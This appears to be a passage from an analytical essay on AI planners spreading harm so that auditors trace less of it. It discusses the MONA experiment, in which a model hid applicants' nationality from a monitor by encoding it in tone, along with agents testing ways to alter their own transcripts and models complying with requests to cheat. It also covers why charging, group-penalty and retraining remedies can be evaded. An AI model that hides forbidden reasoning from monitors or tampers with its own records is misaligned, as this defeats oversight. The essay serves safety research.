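No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to show an AI system choosing one harm over another because auditors would trace less of it. The behaviour has no settled name, so someone may have demonstrated it under another description. The closest evidence comes from systems that learned to get a forbidden result past a monitor.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, to judge invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

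Under ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to maximise total reward, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low debt-to-income ratio, while for an otherwise identical English applicant it warned of very little disposable income.

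An auditor who read either summary alone would find nothing wrong, and the decision at the second step follows reasonably from the summary. The researchers exposed the scheme with a kind of replay, in which they changed only the nationality in the application and saw the model's performance fall sharply. They define a *multi-step reward hack* as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed together to get the reward and none of them is enough alone. The hospital's plans A and B had the same structure, although nobody intended the result.

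The experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. The result is good evidence that training can divide a forbidden decision between two steps that each pass inspection, but weaker evidence that a system will do so to escape a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues do expect penalties to have that effect in more capable systems. In their hypothetical case, an agent trained to make money learns to send ransomware, and training against a scanner teaches it to compress the malicious code instead of giving up the attack.

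Some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tested ways to alter their own transcripts, but the investigators don't describe any agent choosing a harm because it would be harder to trace than another.

### Experiments on people who share or delegate blame

The evidence about people is better. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered participants money if they agreed to the killing of mice. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. Participants in the groups were significantly more likely to agree.

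A group member who agrees makes a difference only if the other seven all refuse. If each of the others has a 30% chance of agreeing, all seven will refuse about 8% of the time, so agreeing kills about 0.7 extra mice on average. If each has a 20% chance, the average is about 1.7, more than the one mouse at stake for someone deciding alone. Group members who thought they were doing less harm could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on what they expected from the others. The experiment measures how people respond when their own choice is less likely to decide the outcome, which is only part of what an audit changes.

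Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, added punishment. Each group of four had 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave A and B 9 each and the two receivers 1 each, or leave the choice to B. A randomly chosen receiver could then give up one point to deduct up to seven from the other players.

Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from an A player who chose the unfair split directly. If A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The share of A players who delegated was 17% without punishment and 56% with it. Punishment made delegating the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

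In a ten-round version, A players delegated 53% of the time in the first half and 66% in the second, while receivers continued to punish mainly B. The A players moved towards the choice that paid them most on average after punishment, which resembles a planner learning from penalties.

In this experiment, delegation shifted the blame without clearly increasing the harm. When receivers could punish, 61% of 36 groups ended up with the fair split if A could delegate, and 63% of 32 groups did if A could not. With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

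People shifted less blame when they delegated to chance. If A let a die decide and the result was unfair, receivers took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as many as when B made the same choice. How much blame a manager shifts by handing a decision to an AI planner could depend on whether people see the planner as more like B or more like the die. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on a hacking attack involving a human and an AI system. In conditions with medium agency, participants put more blame on whichever one carried out the hacking. This is closer to how receivers treated B, which suggests that managers might escape much of the blame.

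The way people give instructions also matters. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. When 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three kinds of software, honesty varied greatly with the method.

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Honest participants |
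|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| Software, following the participant's exact rules | about 75% |
| Software, trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| Software, given a goal between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In the last condition, participants turned a dial with seven settings, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest. Someone who picked at random would have had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest, so the lowest figure may partly reflect the design. The main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead, and a second study with 801 people gave similar percentages.

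A participant who cheated using exact rules had to write that a 1 should become a 6. One who turned the dial towards profit got much the same result without asking for a false report. An auditor looking for a dishonest instruction would find one only in the first case. Köbis and colleagues didn't audit or punish anyone, and they attribute the difference in participants' behaviour to the discomfort of openly asking for something dishonest. They also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would help an auditor if the organisation kept the settings.

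Language models also complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave written instructions to human agents and to four language models, all from 2024 or earlier. People carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in a task about taxes and 95% in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. An organisation that automates all six cuts in plan Y loses the chance that a human employee will refuse to make one of them and so stop the plan.

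### The law against splitting cash deposits

Legislators have dealt before with people who split up an activity to avoid scrutiny. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and people used to avoid the report by making several smaller transactions. Banks must now add up the transactions they know one person has made in a day, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

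The crime depends on intent, since a shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 every evening because the shop takes that much. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid a casino debt with cheques he bought at several banks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a person meant to avoid the report.

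A similar ban would be hard to apply to AI planners. A planner that worked out how to avoid an audit might have intent, and its written reasoning might reveal it, but if plans like Y had spread by selection, there would be no intent to find. The rule about adding up is more useful because it works however the plans came to be divided. It requires a common unit, such as dollars or litres of fuel, and a way to tell which plans belong together. A bank can group deposits by customer, but six cuts proposed by six planners have no customer in common.

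### Charging each plan for the difference it made

Researchers who train many agents together often use *difference rewards*, which score each agent by the total outcome minus the outcome without that agent's contribution. For harm, the charge is

charge for a plan = harm with all the plans − harm without this plan.

This turns the but-for test into a charge. Its advantage is that a planner can reduce its charge only by reducing the total harm, since its choices don't affect the harm that would occur without it. If we set the harm from an empty fuel reserve at 100, the same as the harm from the hospital's plans A and B, the charges are as follows.

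| Plans in force | Charge for each plan | Total charged |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 200 |
| 33 plans that each use 3% of the reserve | 0 | 0 |
| 34 such plans | 100 | 3,400 |
| 35 or more such plans | 0 | 0 |

Charging both A and B the full 100 can cause an overreaction. If A saved 60 and B saved 70, the best outcome would be to keep B and drop A, but each planner would be charged more than it saved, so both might withdraw.

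The zeros are a more serious problem when a planner responds to incentives. A planner that had submitted all 34 plans would owe 3,400, but could reduce that to zero by submitting a 35th. The auditors could close this loophole by removing all of a planner's plans at once, which would make its charge 100. But if two planners had each submitted 34 plans, either would have emptied the reserve on its own, so neither would be charged. The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the plan, so it is no easier to use than a replay.

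### Charging everyone in the group

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a group penalty can work when nobody can observe what each person contributed. If the members of a team divide everything they produce, each has a reason to slack, because they bear only part of the loss. A contract can remove that reason by paying everyone in full when the team reaches its target and penalising everyone when it doesn't. Someone outside the team has to keep the penalties, since the members would otherwise get their money back.

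Suppose six planners each propose one of the cuts in plan Y, and each is charged the full 12 units if the harm occurs. None of them can reduce its charge by spreading the harm over more approvals. The auditors only need to measure the total harm and decide which planners belong to the group, so this remedy works for both interaction harm and overdetermined harm.

It also penalises planners that did nothing wrong. A planner with a harmless plan that saves 3 units could lose 12 because of its neighbours, so it might do better to propose nothing. Every member also has a reason to hide the harm itself, which would be worse for an audit than one planner hiding its own part.

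A shared penalty is also hard to learn from. Suppose 1,000 planners share one penalty, and their plans all add independent random variation of the same size to it. Each planner's own choices then account for a thousandth of the penalty's variance, so a planner would need very roughly 1,000 times as many trials to learn which of its choices matter. Difference rewards remove much of this noise by subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway, but the same subtraction produces the zeros.

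### Training on approval instead of outcomes

The method that gives *MONA* its title, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, aims to stop a system from learning schemes that need several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that comes later, so a system can learn to give up something now in order to set up a later gain. Under MONA, an action earns only

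immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the future. The overseer must judge without seeing how things turned out.

In the loan experiment, a model trained this way scored about as well as it could have without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

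MONA would give the planner no credit for plan Y's first cut merely because the sixth would bring a benefit. This helps if the early cuts look pointless or suspicious by themselves. But if each cut saves money and looks harmless, the overseer will approve all six and the training will encourage them. The overseer is in the same position as someone who reviews plans one at a time, so MONA protects against combined harm only as well as the overseer can foresee it.

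MONA also rules out penalising a planner for what an audit finds, because an audit depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed model then made from the summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Auditors could still use their findings to teach overseers what to look for. That would be slower than penalising the planner directly, but it would give the planner less to exploit.

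MONA has other limits, most of which Farquhar and colleagues set out. It doesn't prevent a harmful action that needs only one step, and a system can still gain by misleading the overseer about that step. A system also can't learn a good strategy that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought the risks from those systems were limited, and they suggested better monitoring first. MONA also wouldn't have helped with plans A and B, because neither planner was pursuing a scheme.

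### Correcting small errors by retraining

If each untraceable harm is small, an organisation might be able to correct the planner before the total becomes serious. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, develops this idea in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the average over a long period. If a system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

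Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and *T* is the total number of decisions. This limits the average loss per decision to about ρ*k*/√*T*. With ρ = 1 and *k* = 100, and ignoring constants, that limit is 1 after 10,000 decisions, which is no better than the worst case, and 0.1 after a million. A proof exists for simpler kinds of model but not for neural networks, where he offers reasons to expect something similar.

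Slow harms weaken the argument. If a harm takes ten times as long to appear, *k* is ten times as large, and the system must make 100 times as many decisions before the average loss falls to the same level. In German markets with two petrol stations, margins took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted pricing software, and the cancers caused by DES took at least a decade to appear.

Thresholds are also a problem because they can make a small draw on a resource high-stakes. Each plan that drew on the hospital's fuel used only 3% of the reserve, but approving the 34th determined whether the hospital had any fuel left, so ρ for that decision was the full harm of running out.

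Christiano says explicitly that retraining requires a good objective, meaning a signal that measures how good or bad each decision was. Plan Y does not meet that condition. If the signal records 1.2 units of harm instead of 12, retraining will move the planner towards Y, and more effective training will move it there faster. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a related strategy of giving top priority, for early, highly capable AI, to safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model. Those safeguards would also have to detect the harm before anyone could correct it.

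Christiano describes how the low-stakes case could go wrong. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision could do much damage, but things could still get steadily worse if people couldn't understand what the AI was doing in each piece.
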